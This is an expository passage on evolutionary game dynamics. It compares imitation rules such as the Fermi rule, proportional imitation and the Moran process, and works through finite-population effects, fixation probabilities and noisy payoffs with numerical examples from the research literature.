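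Binmore and Samuelson call these people muddlers, to distinguish them from the maximizers of earlier models. Maximizers choose the best reply to what others are doing, except for rare, arbitrary mistakes. A muddler can give up a good strategy after bad luck and copy someone who is using a worse one. In a large population such errors largely cancel out, so the replicator equation is a good guide to which equilibrium the population reaches first. It is less useful over much longer periods, when chance can eventually move the population from one equilibrium to another.

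This matters most in a coordination game. Suppose a hundred people follow one convention, and the other becomes worth adopting only when about a third of the others follow it. If people are maximizers, 33 of them must make a mistake at the same time for the population to switch, since anyone who errs alone soon goes back. If they are muddlers, one experimenter may be enough, because people dissatisfied for unrelated reasons may copy the experimenter, and others may then copy them. With a mutation rate of one in a thousand and each person reconsidering once per period on average, Binmore and Samuelson report an expected wait of about 300,000 periods for muddlers and about 1.7 × 10⁷² for maximizers. The two models can also favour different conventions.

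### Aspirations that adapt

People's aspiration levels tend to rise when things go well and fall when they go badly, but the replicator equation can still hold. If everyone shares the same level A and leaves strategy i with probability q_i = c + b(A − F_i), where b and c are constants, then A and c cancel in q̄ − q_i, leaving b(F_i − F̄). A can therefore change over time without affecting how the strategies' shares evolve, as long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

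The link to the replicator dynamics breaks when people's standards depend on their own histories. Two people who use the same strategy and earn the same payoff may then behave differently because one is used to earning more. The population state alone no longer determines how the shares will change, so one must also track everyone's aspirations. Many models of this kind also drop copying. With only two actions, a dissatisfied person can try the other one.

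In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) study two people who repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. A player may switch actions only if their latest payoff fell below their aspiration level, and the probability of switching depends on the size of the shortfall. Each player's aspiration level moves gradually towards the payoffs they receive, and occasionally a small random disturbance shifts it. If aspirations adapt slowly enough and disturbances are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run. Karandikar and colleagues prove a similar result for games of coordination and common interest.

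With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose both players are used to getting 3, and one of them defects after a disturbance. The other gets 0, is dissatisfied and soon defects too, so both get 1. If their aspirations have adapted slowly, both still expect nearly 3, so they keep switching until they happen to cooperate at the same time, which satisfies them both. Mutual defection can last only between players who have come to expect no more than 1, and even then a disturbance that raises one player's aspiration can start more switching that ends in cooperation.

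By contrast, cooperation in this game always shrinks under the replicator equation. The equation describes people who meet random strangers, so a defector's gains do not depend on how any one victim reacts, whereas in a lasting pair the victim's reaction determines what the defector earns next.

Aspirations based on the population's average payoff can have a similar effect if pairs stay together. With the payoffs above, the average cannot exceed 3, so cooperating pairs are always satisfied, while defecting pairs are dissatisfied as soon as any other pair does better. Changing partners weakens this effect. In *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Vega Redondo and Palomino, 1996), people play a new partner each round and share an aspiration level. If they respond strongly enough to dissatisfaction, some cooperation survives, but always among less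 than half of the population.

Cooperation can spread even among strangers, depending on whom people compare themselves with. Posch (2001), in *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation*, sets the aspiration level at another person's latest payoff and lets dissatisfied people copy that person, which amounts to imitate if better. In one version, people compare payoffs with the stranger they are about to play. Whoever earned less copies the other, so from then on both members of every pair make the same choice. When someone from a cooperating pair meets someone from a defecting pair, the cooperator has earned 3 and the defector 1, so the defector switches. Two people now defect together only if both were already defectors, so the share of defectors is squared in each round. It falls from 90 per cent to about 3 per cent in five rounds.

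If people instead compare payoffs with one stranger and then play another, Posch finds that everyone ends up defecting. A defector who has exploited someone now looks successful to third parties, who copy the defection and try it on somebody else. Posch's formula implies that cooperation falls from 90 per cent to under 1 per cent in nine rounds. In the version where people play the person they compare themselves with, Posch also adds people who always defect. Some cooperation survives as long as these permanent defectors make up less than half of the population.

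## What does the Fermi rule do, and what does its selection intensity control?

Computer models of copying often replace the linear responses of proportional imitation and dissatisfied copying with an S-shaped one. Under the Fermi rule, a person looks at one other person and copies them with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

where the gap is the other person's payoff minus one's own. The number β, the selection intensity, sets how strongly payoff gaps affect copying. Physicists use the same curve, the Fermi function, to describe how particles fill energy levels at a given temperature, and β corresponds to one divided by the temperature.

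When β is 0, the probability of copying is 50 per cent, whatever the payoffs. If the other person earned 0.3 more, the probability of copying them is 57 per cent at β = 1 and 95 per cent at β = 10. If they earned 0.3 less, it is 43 per cent at β = 1 and 5 per cent at β = 10. As β grows without limit, the rule becomes "imitate if better", with a 50 per cent chance of copying when payoffs are equal. Traulsen and Hauert (2009) point out in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that only the order of the payoffs matters in that limit.

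The curve can also be interpreted as the result of mistakes. According to *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games* (2009), people who follow the "imitate if better" rule produce a similar curve when random disturbances affect the payoffs they compare. The match is exact if the error in the perceived gap follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavy tails. Its standard deviation is about 1.8/β, so β = 10 describes people who typically misjudge gaps by almost 0.2.

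### Copying and best response

In 1993 the economist Lawrence Blume used the formula for players who compare their own options instead of copying others. The players sit on a grid, and each works out what every available action would earn against the neighbours' current behaviour. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, they choose an action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/K), where K measures noise. With two actions this is the Fermi formula with β = 1/K, except that the gap is between two payoffs the same player could get. Without noise, players always choose the best response to their neighbours, a case Blume went on to study in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*.

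Szabó and Tőke turned the Fermi function into a copying rule in their 1998 paper, *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*. Each player picks a random neighbour and compares their total payoffs from the last round. They included noise to allow irrational choices, and chose the rule partly because it suited their method of approximation. On such a grid, the selection intensity β can determine whether cooperation survives. When mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and defecting against a cooperator gave b, cooperators survived for b up to about 1.85 at β = 10, but only up to 1.66 at β = 2.

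The two rules share a formula, so their limits are easy to confuse. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) use the Fermi rule for copying in a model of whether AI researchers follow ethics guidelines. They state in a footnote that the rule becomes best response as the selection intensity goes to infinity, and that an intensity of 1 gives the replicator equation. Both claims are incorrect, but the errors don't affect their results, which they computed from the formula itself at an intensity of 5.

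As selection intensity increases, the Fermi rule approaches imitate if better, which can give very different results from best response. Suppose 1 per cent of a population uses the better of two strategies and everyone reconsiders once. Under best response, the other 99 per cent all adopt it, whereas under imitate if better, only those who happen to see one of its users do so, about 1 per cent of the population. When there are more than two strategies, a copier may also adopt one that is better than their own but not the best.

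### The mean dynamic

Let x be the share of the population using strategy A, and G the average payoff of A minus that of B. Users of each strategy come across the other equally often, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x) [1/(1 + exp(−βG)) − 1/(1 + exp(βG))]

Multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(βG) gives both fractions the same denominator. The bracket is then (exp(βG) − 1)/(exp(βG) + 1), which is the hyperbolic tangent of βG/2, and the mean dynamic is

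dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(βG/2)

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, derived this equation for a large population. tanh(z) is close to z when z is near zero, and levels off at 1 or −1 when z is far from zero. To first order in β, the right-hand side is therefore (β/2) x(1 − x)G. With two strategies, (1 − x)G is A's payoff minus the population average, so this is the replicator equation at β/2 times the usual speed.

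In the first section's example, a fifth of the population uses A and earns 0.3 more than the rest. At β = 1, A's share rises by 0.0238 in one round, close to the 0.0240 given by the first-order formula. At β = 10, it rises by 0.145, but the formula gives 0.24, which is impossible because only 0.16 of the population are B users looking at an A user. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, note that the Fermi rule does not reproduce the replicator equation even in an infinite population.

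In a two-strategy game, the discrepancy affects only how fast the population changes. The hyperbolic tangent has the same sign as G and is zero only when G is zero, so the population moves in the same direction as under the replicator equation and comes to rest at the same states.

With three strategies, the Fermi rule and the replicator equation can also differ in whether a strategy grows or declines. Suppose 30 per cent of people use a strategy that pays 1, 30 per cent use one that pays 0.2, and 40 per cent use one that pays 0. The middle strategy earns less than the average of 0.36, so it declines under the replicator equation. Under the Fermi rule with β = 20, it grows because it gains more users from the strategy that pays 0 than it loses to the one that pays 1. The rest points are the same under both, since the best strategy in use keeps growing until all the strategies in use earn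 the same.

### The chance of taking over a small population

The Fermi rule is popular with theorists largely because it makes fixation probabilities easy to calculate. A fixation probability is the chance that a strategy used by a few eventually takes over a finite population. Suppose j of N people use A, and one randomly chosen person at a time looks at another and may copy them. The number of A users can rise or fall by one. Both steps require an A user and a B user to meet in the right roles, which is equally likely either way, so the ratio of the backward to the forward probability is

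(1 + exp(−βG_j))/(1 + exp(βG_j)) = exp(−βG_j)

where G_j is the payoff gap when there are j users of A.

Let φ_j be the chance that A takes over from there. It must equal the average of the chances after the next step, and rearranging that condition gives

φ_{j+1} − φ_j = exp(−βG_j) (φ_j − φ_{j−1})

Each extra user therefore adds exp(−βG_j) times as much to A's chances as the previous one did. The increments have to add up to 1, because φ_0 is 0 and φ_N is 1. Starting with k users, the fixation probability is the sum of the first k increments divided by the sum of all N:

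φ_k = Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} exp(−β(G_1 + … + G_i)) / Σ_{i=0}^{N−1} exp(−β(G_1 + … + G_i))

Under the Fermi rule, the product of ratios becomes a sum of payoff gaps inside an exponential, which doesn't happen under most other rules. When the selection intensity β is 0, φ_k rises by the same amount each time k increases by one, so φ_k is k/N.

Traulsen and colleagues worked through three games in a population of 20, in which everyone plays everyone else and adds up the payoffs. They checked the formula against 10,000 simulated runs for each starting point and found close agreement.

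In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Each of the 20 players plays the other 19, and a defector's total is always 21 higher than a cooperator's. If half the population cooperates at first, the formula gives cooperation an 11 per cent chance of taking over when the selection intensity β is 0.01, and a chance of less than one in a billion when β is 0.1.

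The Stag Hunt is a coordination game in which mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff and cooperating alone gives the lowest. With payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating alone, both strategies earn the same when 11 of the 20 individuals cooperate. At β = 0.01, a population that starts with 6 cooperators ends up all cooperating in 21 per cent of cases, and one that starts with 16 does so in 84 per cent. At β = 0.1, those figures are 1 and 99 per cent. A higher selection intensity makes the outcome depend more strongly on whether the population starts above or below 11 cooperators.

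In the Snowdrift game it is best to do the opposite of the other player, so the replicator equation predicts a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. But a finite population without experimentation must eventually end up all cooperating or all defecting. At selection intensity β = 0.05, cooperation has about a 15 per cent chance of taking over, and this hardly depends on the starting number as long as between a quarter and three quarters of people cooperate. At β = 0.1 the chance is only about 2 per cent, and it stays nearly the same over a wider range of starting numbers. The starting number hardly matters within these ranges because the population first moves to the predicted mixture. That mixture is 9 cooperators out of 20, slightly nearer to universal defection, and stronger selection magnifies the effect of this small asymmetry. Stronger selection also lengthens the time until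 one strategy takes over, which can become so long that the predicted mixture better describes what an observer would see.

### A linear rule and the Moran process

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, had earlier proposed a straight-line version, in which a person copies another with probability

1/2 + (w/2) × payoff gap/(largest possible gap)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. The probability of copying upwards minus that of copying downwards is w times the gap divided by its largest possible size. The mean dynamic is thus exactly the replicator equation, multiplied by a constant. By Schlag's theorem the rule is also improving, even when people compare single payoffs, and at w = 1 it has the steepest slope allowed. In the safe-or-gamble example, safe users then copy gamblers with probability 0.55 and gamblers copy safe users with probability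 0.45, giving the familiar net flow of 0.10.

The Moran process comes from population genetics. An individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, usually 1 − w + w × payoff, and the offspring replaces a random member of the population. Read as imitation, it means that people pick whom to copy in proportion to fitness and then always copy them. This requires information about the whole population, which is why Traulsen and colleagues wanted a rule based on comparing two people. The mean dynamic is

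dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i − F̄)/(Γ + F̄)

where F̄ is the average payoff and Γ = (1 − w)/w, so the denominator is proportional to average fitness. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, where the average payoff falls from near 3 to 1, the Moran process at w = 1 starts at about a third of the replicator equation's speed and accelerates until it matches it.

Within one population, dividing by average fitness changes only how fast the shares move along their path. When two populations play against each other, each has its own average, so the paths themselves can differ. Traulsen and colleagues give the example of a game between males and females where each side's best behaviour keeps changing in response to the other's. In infinite populations, the shares circle the equilibrium for ever under the replicator equation but spiral into it under the Moran version.

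In both the Moran process and the Fermi rule, people copy a strategy without considering whether it would suit them. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) proves that when members of a population have different payoffs, rules based only on other people's success put an upper limit on cooperation. Cooperation can exceed that limit if people instead compare their payoff with what they could earn by switching, or with an aspiration level.

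### Average payoffs and single payoffs

The Fermi rule isn't linear, so by Schlag's theorem it can't be an improving rule at any β above 0. In the safe-or-gamble example, a gambler is 0.7 ahead of a safe user with probability 0.4, and 0.3 behind otherwise. The difference between the two directions of copying is again a hyperbolic tangent, so the net flow to the gamble per meeting is

0.4 tanh(0.35β) − 0.6 tanh(0.15β)

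If people could compare average payoffs, it would be tanh(0.05β), because the gamble pays 0.1 more on average.

| Selection intensity | Net flow to the gamble, single payoffs | Net flow to the gamble, average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| β = 2 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| β = 5 | −0.005 | 0.245 |
| β = 10 | −0.144 | 0.462 |
| β → ∞ | −0.200 | 1.000 |

When players compare single payoffs, the population moves towards the better action until the selection intensity β reaches about 4.9, and towards the worse one above that. At low β, the probability of copying rises nearly linearly with the payoff gap over the whole range of gaps. At high β, either gap is big enough to make copying almost certain, as under the imitate-if-better rule.

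Even at β = 1, people would drift away from the gamble if it won with probability 0.305, although it would still be slightly better than the safe action. This error occurs for winning probabilities from 0.300 to 0.307 at β = 1, and from 0.300 to 0.476 at β = 10.

Most Fermi models avoid the problem by using average payoffs. *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (2026), for instance, assumes that people make predictions for many rounds before anyone imitates, so they compare expected payoffs. This is reasonable if people copy that rarely.

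Traulsen and colleagues suggest that random variation in payoffs might act like a change in β, with the approximation improving as the variation narrows. This approximation can fail, as the table shows. Using average payoffs, every positive β gives a flow towards the gamble, so no adjusted β can reproduce the table's flow of −0.144.

### The units of selection intensity

The value of β can be interpreted only if the payoff scale is known, because the formula depends on the product of β and the payoff gap. Measuring payoffs in cents instead of euros makes the gaps a hundred times larger, so β must be a hundred times smaller to describe the same behaviour. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, show that multiplying all payoffs by a factor is equivalent to multiplying β by it, while adding a constant to all payoffs has no effect. But an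 added constant does affect the Moran process, as *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) notes, because a given gap matters less when everyone's fitness is higher.

Summing payoffs instead of averaging them also changes their scale. In the population of 20, each person plays 19 games, so β = 0.1 on total payoffs is the same as β = 1.9 on average payoffs per game. Bladon and colleagues set selection strength to 1, but their players add up payoffs over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so two permanent cooperators get 30 each and two permanent defectors get 10 each. When two people's payoffs differ by 20, the Fermi rule at β = 1 is practically indistinguishable from imitate if better.

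Some results depend little on the strength of selection. In the simulations of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), people also compare total payoffs, and the number of partners each person chooses varies from 1 to 100. More games mean larger totals and so, in effect, stronger selection, but the outcomes barely changed. High payoffs emerged for a broad range of β, with losses in some games at β = 1,000.

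### How far weak-selection results carry over

Theorists often study weak selection, where payoffs only slightly influence copying. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, asked how much the choice of rule matters there. They considered two-strategy games in well-mixed populations, with any rule whose copying probability is a smooth function g of β times the payoff gap. They required g(0) to be positive, so that people sometimes copy someone with the same payoff, and the slope g′(0) to be nonzero.

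If we expand a single newcomer's fixation probability in powers of β, the first- and second-order terms depend on the rule only through 2g′(0)/g(0). Rescaling β can absorb this number, so all such rules then agree up to second order. The Moran process generally agrees with them only to first order. An exception is the version in which fitness is exp(β × payoff), which has exactly the same fixation probabilities as the Fermi rule at any selection intensity.

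This supports using the Fermi rule to study which strategy is likely to take over under weak selection. It gives less support for using the rule to study how long that takes, because no rescaling of β makes different rules agree on fixation times beyond first order. Wu and colleagues also cite work showing that the Fermi rule can differ considerably from the Moran process in games with three strategies, even under weak selection. Other work they cite shows that in structured populations, the choice of process can determine whether selection favours cooperation.

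"Weak" is also a stricter condition here than in the mean dynamic. The replicator equation is a good approximation only if β times the payoff gap is small, and the first-order expansion requires that product to be small even after multiplying by the population size. Suppose the gap is always 1, β is 0.01 and there are 1,000 people. The mean dynamic is then almost exactly the replicator equation, but the first-order formula underestimates the chance that a single user of the better strategy takes over. It gives 0.6 per cent, while the actual chance is 1 per cent, ten times the chance under coin-flip copying.

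The result does not apply to proportional imitation or imitate if better, because people using these rules never copy someone whose payoff equals their own. If they compare average payoffs, they switch only to the better strategy, however small the gap. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a single defector among 19 cooperators is then certain to take over, whereas under the Fermi rule its chance of doing so falls towards one in twenty as β approaches zero.

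## How closely does a finite population of copiers follow the equation?

A large population stays close to the replicator equation's path for a while, but it may not end up where the equation predicts. Even if everyone copies in exactly the right proportion, the outcome can differ because chance effects add up over time or because everyone revises at once. It can also differ if a few people use a different rule.

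### Cycles that drift outwards

A round is the time it takes each of N people to reconsider once on average. Under the linear rule from the previous section, a strategy's share x changes in one round by roughly the amount the equation predicts, plus a random error with a standard deviation of about √(x(1 − x)/N). At x = 0.5, this standard deviation is about 5 percentage points for 100 people and half a point for 10,000.

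In a Prisoner's Dilemma these errors matter little, because defection is likely to take over anyway. Traulsen and colleagues ran a million simulations for each population size N and examined them at the time when the equation predicts that half the population defects. The error in the average share of defectors and the variance between runs both shrank in proportion to 1/N.

Errors matter much more in their game between males and females. When most males are philanderers, females do better if they are coy, insisting on a long courtship. Faithful males then do better than philanderers, but once most males are faithful, females gain by skipping the courtship, and philanderers do better again. Each encounter gives one side 1 and the other −1. If x is the share of faithful males and y the share of coy females, the replicator equation keeps the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) constant, so the shares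 circle the equilibrium on closed loops. The product is largest at the equilibrium, where both shares are one half, and zero when all males or all females behave alike.

In a finite population, the product falls on average. For example, if chance moves x from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6, x(1 − x) drops from 0.25 to 0.24. The changes that the equation predicts cancel out between the two populations, but these losses accumulate. With N males and N females reconsidering one at a time, the expected product falls by a fraction 2/N per round. It halves in about 35 rounds with 100 of each sex, and in about 350 rounds with 1,000. Every finite population therefore spirals outwards until one strategy is lost, and closed loops occur only in the limit of an infinite population.

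Under the Moran process, selection pulls the shares towards the equilibrium while chance pushes them away. Traulsen and colleagues found that the shares spiral outwards in populations below a critical size and inwards in larger ones. Stronger selection lowers this critical size.

### Crime and inspection

This drift can change a conclusion about policy. In the inspection game, citizens choose whether to commit a crime, and inspectors choose whether to check on them. A criminal gains g but loses p as a penalty if an inspector checks. Checking costs an inspector k, and catching a criminal earns a reward r. At the only equilibrium, a share k/r of citizens commit crimes, since at any other crime rate inspectors would all prefer to check or all prefer not to. The penalty does not appear in k/r, so a harsher penalty reduces inspections instead of crime. Under the replicator equation, the shares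 circle this equilibrium, and crime averages exactly k/r over each circuit.

In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, starting with half the citizens committing crimes and half the inspectors checking. Both groups used proportional imitation and compared payoffs from single encounters. Chance eventually ended the cycles, and the outcome now depended on the penalty. For a given gain from crime, crime almost always died out if the penalty was very large or only just above the gain, but it usually took over at penalties in between.

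The shape of the loops explains this pattern. With a very large penalty, the loop passes so close to zero crime that a small fluctuation removes the last criminals. With a penalty barely above the gain, the loop passes close to the point where every inspector checks. Once they all do, they have no one to copy who doesn't check, so they keep checking and crime slowly disappears.

When there are very few inspectors, the penalty stops mattering again and the initial crime rate decides the outcome. Everyone turns to crime if, and only if, crime starts below k/r, because all the inspectors then give up checking before the citizens have changed much. This result depends on the assumption that one citizen and one inspector reconsider at each step, so if there are a hundred times fewer inspectors than citizens, each inspector reconsiders a hundred times as often as each citizen. The outcomes are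 final only because nobody experiments. If no inspectors were checking, a single new criminal could start crime spreading again.

### Stable mixtures last much longer

The equation is a better guide when it predicts a stable mixture, as in the Snowdrift game, because selection pulls the population back after each fluctuation. Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, calculated how long such a mixture lasts. Let s be the payoff advantage of strategy A when almost everyone uses B, and t the advantage of B when almost everyone uses A. Under the Fermi rule, the expected time until B takes over grows as

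√N × exp(βN s²/(2(s + t)))

For A, t² replaces s² in the exponent. If s and t are both 1 and the selection intensity β is 0.1, the exponential factor is about 12 for 100 people and about 70 billion for 1,000. The formula holds only when β is well above 1/N, because with weaker selection, chance can remove a strategy before the mixture has formed.

### When everyone revises at once

In the derivation of the replicator equation, people reconsider one at a time, so payoffs adjust after every switch. If everyone reconsiders at once, the population can overshoot.

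Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, study this in a simple congestion game. People meet in pairs and get nothing if both chose the same strategy. Otherwise the A user gets p and the B user gets 1 − p. When a share x of the population uses A, its average payoff exceeds that of B by p − x, so the equilibrium is at x = p. In one round of proportional imitation, x changes to

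x + δ x(1 − x)(p − x)

where δ is the step size. Under the replicator equation, every population that starts with both strategies converges to p.

Each round multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium p by 1 − δp(1 − p), where δ is the step size. If δ is greater than 2/(p(1 − p)), this factor is below −1 and the overshoot grows. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that up to this threshold the population converges to p from any mixed start. If p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, it converges at every step size that keeps the shares between 0 and 1. If p is between those values, almost no starting point leads to p once δ passes the threshold. If p is between about 0.44 and 0.56, large enough steps produce chaos, in which some paths come arbitrarily close together and then separate again, infinitely often. At p = 0.45, the equilibrium becomes unstable at a step size of about 8.1, and a cycle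 of period three, which implies chaos, appears at about 12.5.

People cannot produce these steps if each looks at only one other person. The probability of copying is δ times the payoff gap, and it cannot exceed 1. At p = 0.5 the gap can reach 0.5, so δ can be at most 2, but instability begins at δ = 8. For other values of p, the instability threshold is more than four times the largest possible δ. The population therefore approaches p steadily if each person looks at one other per round, even when everyone revises at the same time.

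How closely the population follows the equation depends on individuals copying with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. Suppose instead that p is 0.5 and everyone applies the "imitate if better" rule at the same time, comparing average payoffs. A's share then goes from 45 per cent to 70, 49, 74 and 54 per cent in successive rounds, and keeps swinging.

Proportional copying can become unstable if people act on old information. Suppose payoff figures come out once per period, and people copy using the latest figures until the next ones appear. The shares then follow the exponential weights algorithm, a learning method from computer science that Falniowski and Mertikopoulos also analyse. The threshold for δ is the same, so the equilibrium can become unstable only if people reconsider more than four times per update on average. At p = 0.5, if payoff gaps have their strongest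 possible effect and people reconsider five times per update on average, A's share ends up alternating between about 14 and 86 per cent.

In *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons*, Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024) extend the chaos result to every two-strategy game in which each strategy does better when it is rare. They let people respond more steeply in one direction than in the other, and prove that suitable slopes and a large enough step always produce chaos. But the slopes in their proof are extreme. With an equilibrium at 40 per cent A and the largest step, every A user would switch at once when 70 per cent of people use A, although only 30 per cent of the people they might look at use B. Bielawski and colleagues also note that chaotic starting points can be so rare that almost every population still settles at the equilibrium.

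In the game between males and females, the population overshoots however small the step. When everyone revises at once, the population moves in a straight line, but the loop it should follow is curved, so it always lands slightly outside. Suppose 70 per cent of males are faithful, half the females are coy, and everyone revises once under the linear rule at full strength. If x is the share of faithful males and y the share of coy females, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) falls by 4 per cent. With 1,000 of each sex revising one at a time, chance alone would take about 20 rounds to lower it by as much.

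### Populations that do not all copy in proportion

*From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) studies people who copy the strategy of the highest earner in the whole population. People belong to several types with different payoffs, so the top earner's strategy may not suit those who copy it. In small populations, the mix of strategies can fluctuate forever. In simulations with 40 to 320 people of six types, and with 131 to 1,048 people of ten types, the fluctuations shrank as the population grew. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that the fluctuations vanish as the population size approaches infinity.

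The limiting equation does not depend on the size of payoff gaps. While the top earner uses A, everyone who reconsiders adopts A, so A's share x grows at rate 1 − x, and while the top earner uses B, x falls at rate x. In the six-type example, a population that starts with 35 per cent A users moves to about 51 per cent and stays there, because the top earner uses A just below that level and B just above it.

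Mixing two rules can lead to an equilibrium that neither would reach alone. Golman (2010), in *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, combines a proportional rule that gives the replicator equation's path with "imitate the best", under which people copy the person they see only if that person's action is currently the best one. The game has five actions, with payoffs that depend on a large number K:

| Action | Payoff |
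|---|---|
| 1 | K against action 5, otherwise 0 |
| 2 | ln K, minus K when it meets action 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 1 against itself, just under 1 against action 4, otherwise 0 |
| 4 | Just under 1 against everything |
| 5 | −K² against everything |

Actions 2, 3 and 4 each have an equilibrium in which everyone uses that action, and the payoff is lowest in the equilibrium for action 4. As K grows, almost every starting point leads to action 2 under imitate the best, to action 3 under the replicator equation, and to action 4 under any fixed mixture of the two rules.

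Action 1 is the best choice at first because it exploits action 5. Under the imitate-the-best rule, people abandon every other action equally fast, so actions 3 and 4 become too rare to hurt action 2, which takes over once action 5 has nearly disappeared. Under the replicator equation, action 5 does so badly that all the others gain on it at first. Actions 3 and 4 become common enough to stop action 2, and action 3 wins because it does better as it spreads. Under the mixture, actions 3 and 4 also stay common enough to stop action 2. But when action 1 stops doing well, action 4 is the best choice, and the people who imitate the best spread it before action 3 can catch up.

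Golman proves that an arbitrarily small share of either rule is enough if K is large enough, but how large K must be depends on which rule is rare. Suppose all five actions start equally common. If people imitate the best once in a hundred reconsiderations and otherwise copy in proportion, K = 100 is enough for action 4 to win. If they instead copy in proportion once in a hundred and otherwise imitate the best, action 2 still wins at K = 100, and K would need more than 200 digits to change that. A small share of the other rule changes the outcome more easily when most copying is proportional, because action 5 widens the range of payoffs so much that proportional copiers barely respond to differences among the other actions.

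### When the equation is a fair guide

The equation predicts the outcome reliably only when the population is large enough that the random error is small compared with the distance to any tipping point. In Sandholm's coordination game, the better convention spreads only if more than a third of people already follow it. If 36 of 100 people follow it and everyone uses the linear rule, an error of 5 percentage points in the first round can reverse the outcome. With 10,000 people the error is half a point, so a reversal is much less likely. Even in a large population, a strategy with only a few users can disappear by chance.

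How far ahead the equation can predict depends on the type of outcome. A stable mixture lasts practically for ever once βN is in the hundreds, if the payoff advantages s and t are around 1. For cycles, a prediction should cover only a small fraction of N rounds. In the game between males and females, the expected product falls by about a tenth in N/20 rounds, which is 50 rounds with 1,000 of each sex. Near the equilibrium, 50 rounds are enough for about four circuits under the linear rule at full strength, but less than half a circuit at a tenth of that strength.

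Proportional copiers in the congestion game converge as long as they reconsider no more than about four times between payoff updates. Following a cycle requires smaller steps, because overshooting pushes the population outward. If a twentieth of the population revises at a time, instead of everyone, this outward drift per round is about a twentieth as large. With 1,000 of each sex, that is about as large as the drift due to chance.

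## What spreads when payoffs are noisy and people rely on word of mouth?

The random errors in the last section shrink as the population grows because each person's luck is independent of everyone else's, but some luck is shared. Suppose farmers choose between two crops, and each farmer's payoff varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the variation comes from pests in individual fields, the average payoff of 10,000 farmers growing the same crop has a standard deviation of only about 0.003. If it comes from weather that damages one crop but not the other, the standard deviation of the average stays at 0.3 however many farmers grow that crop. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, call these shared variations aggregate shocks and point out that the usual reason for ignoring luck in a large population does not apply to them.

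### Individual luck and the better realization

When luck differs between people, a large population follows a predictable path that depends on how people respond to luck. In *Stochastic approximation to understand simple simulation models*, Izquierdo and Izquierdo studied the imitate-if-better rule applied to single payoffs, now called "imitate the better realization". Under this rule, the observer doesn't know whom the other person had met. The rule can favour the worse of two actions.

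Their example is the Hawk-Dove game. A Hawk gets 3 against a Dove and 0 against another Hawk, while a Dove gets 2 against a Dove and 1 against a Hawk. Let x be the share of Hawks. A Dove switches only on seeing a Hawk who has just met a Dove, which produces a flow of x(1 − x)². A Hawk switches only after meeting another Hawk, when any Dove looks better, and this produces a flow of x²(1 − x). The difference is

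dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

so the population settles at half Hawks. With these payoffs the replicator equation is exactly the same, because Hawks earn 1 − 2x more than Doves on average. But if a Hawk got 10 against a Dove instead of 3, the replicator equation would lead to 89 per cent Hawks. Under imitate the better realization, the population would still settle at half, since 10 beats a Dove's payoff just as 3 did.

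Small populations eventually become all Hawks. A lone Hawk always has the highest payoff and never switches, so Hawks cannot die out, whereas Doves can. If half the population starts as Hawks and one person reconsiders per round, a population of six has a 46 per cent chance of becoming all Hawks within 100 rounds, and a population of twelve has a 0.6 per cent chance.

Loginov compared the two equations more generally. When a game has only two possible payoffs, such as winning and losing, every gap between unequal payoffs has the same size, and the equations differ only in speed. In any game with two strategies, unless their average payoffs tie at every state, the equations have the same number of resting points with the same stability, but the positions of those points can differ. In one coordination game, the first strategy pays 10 against itself and 0 against the second, and the second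 always pays 3. The first strategy spreads under the replicator equation once 30 per cent of people use it, but under imitate the better realization it needs 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, it pays 4 on average, more than the second strategy's 3. It still declines under imitate the better realization, because 60 per cent of its users have just received nothing.

With three strategies, the two equations can predict different kinds of behaviour. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, let every win give a payoff of b and every loss a payoff of −a. Under the replicator equation, the shares spiral towards an equal mixture if b is larger than a, and away from it if b is smaller. Under the rule "imitate the better realization", the shares always follow closed loops, because changing a or b does not change which payoff is higher.

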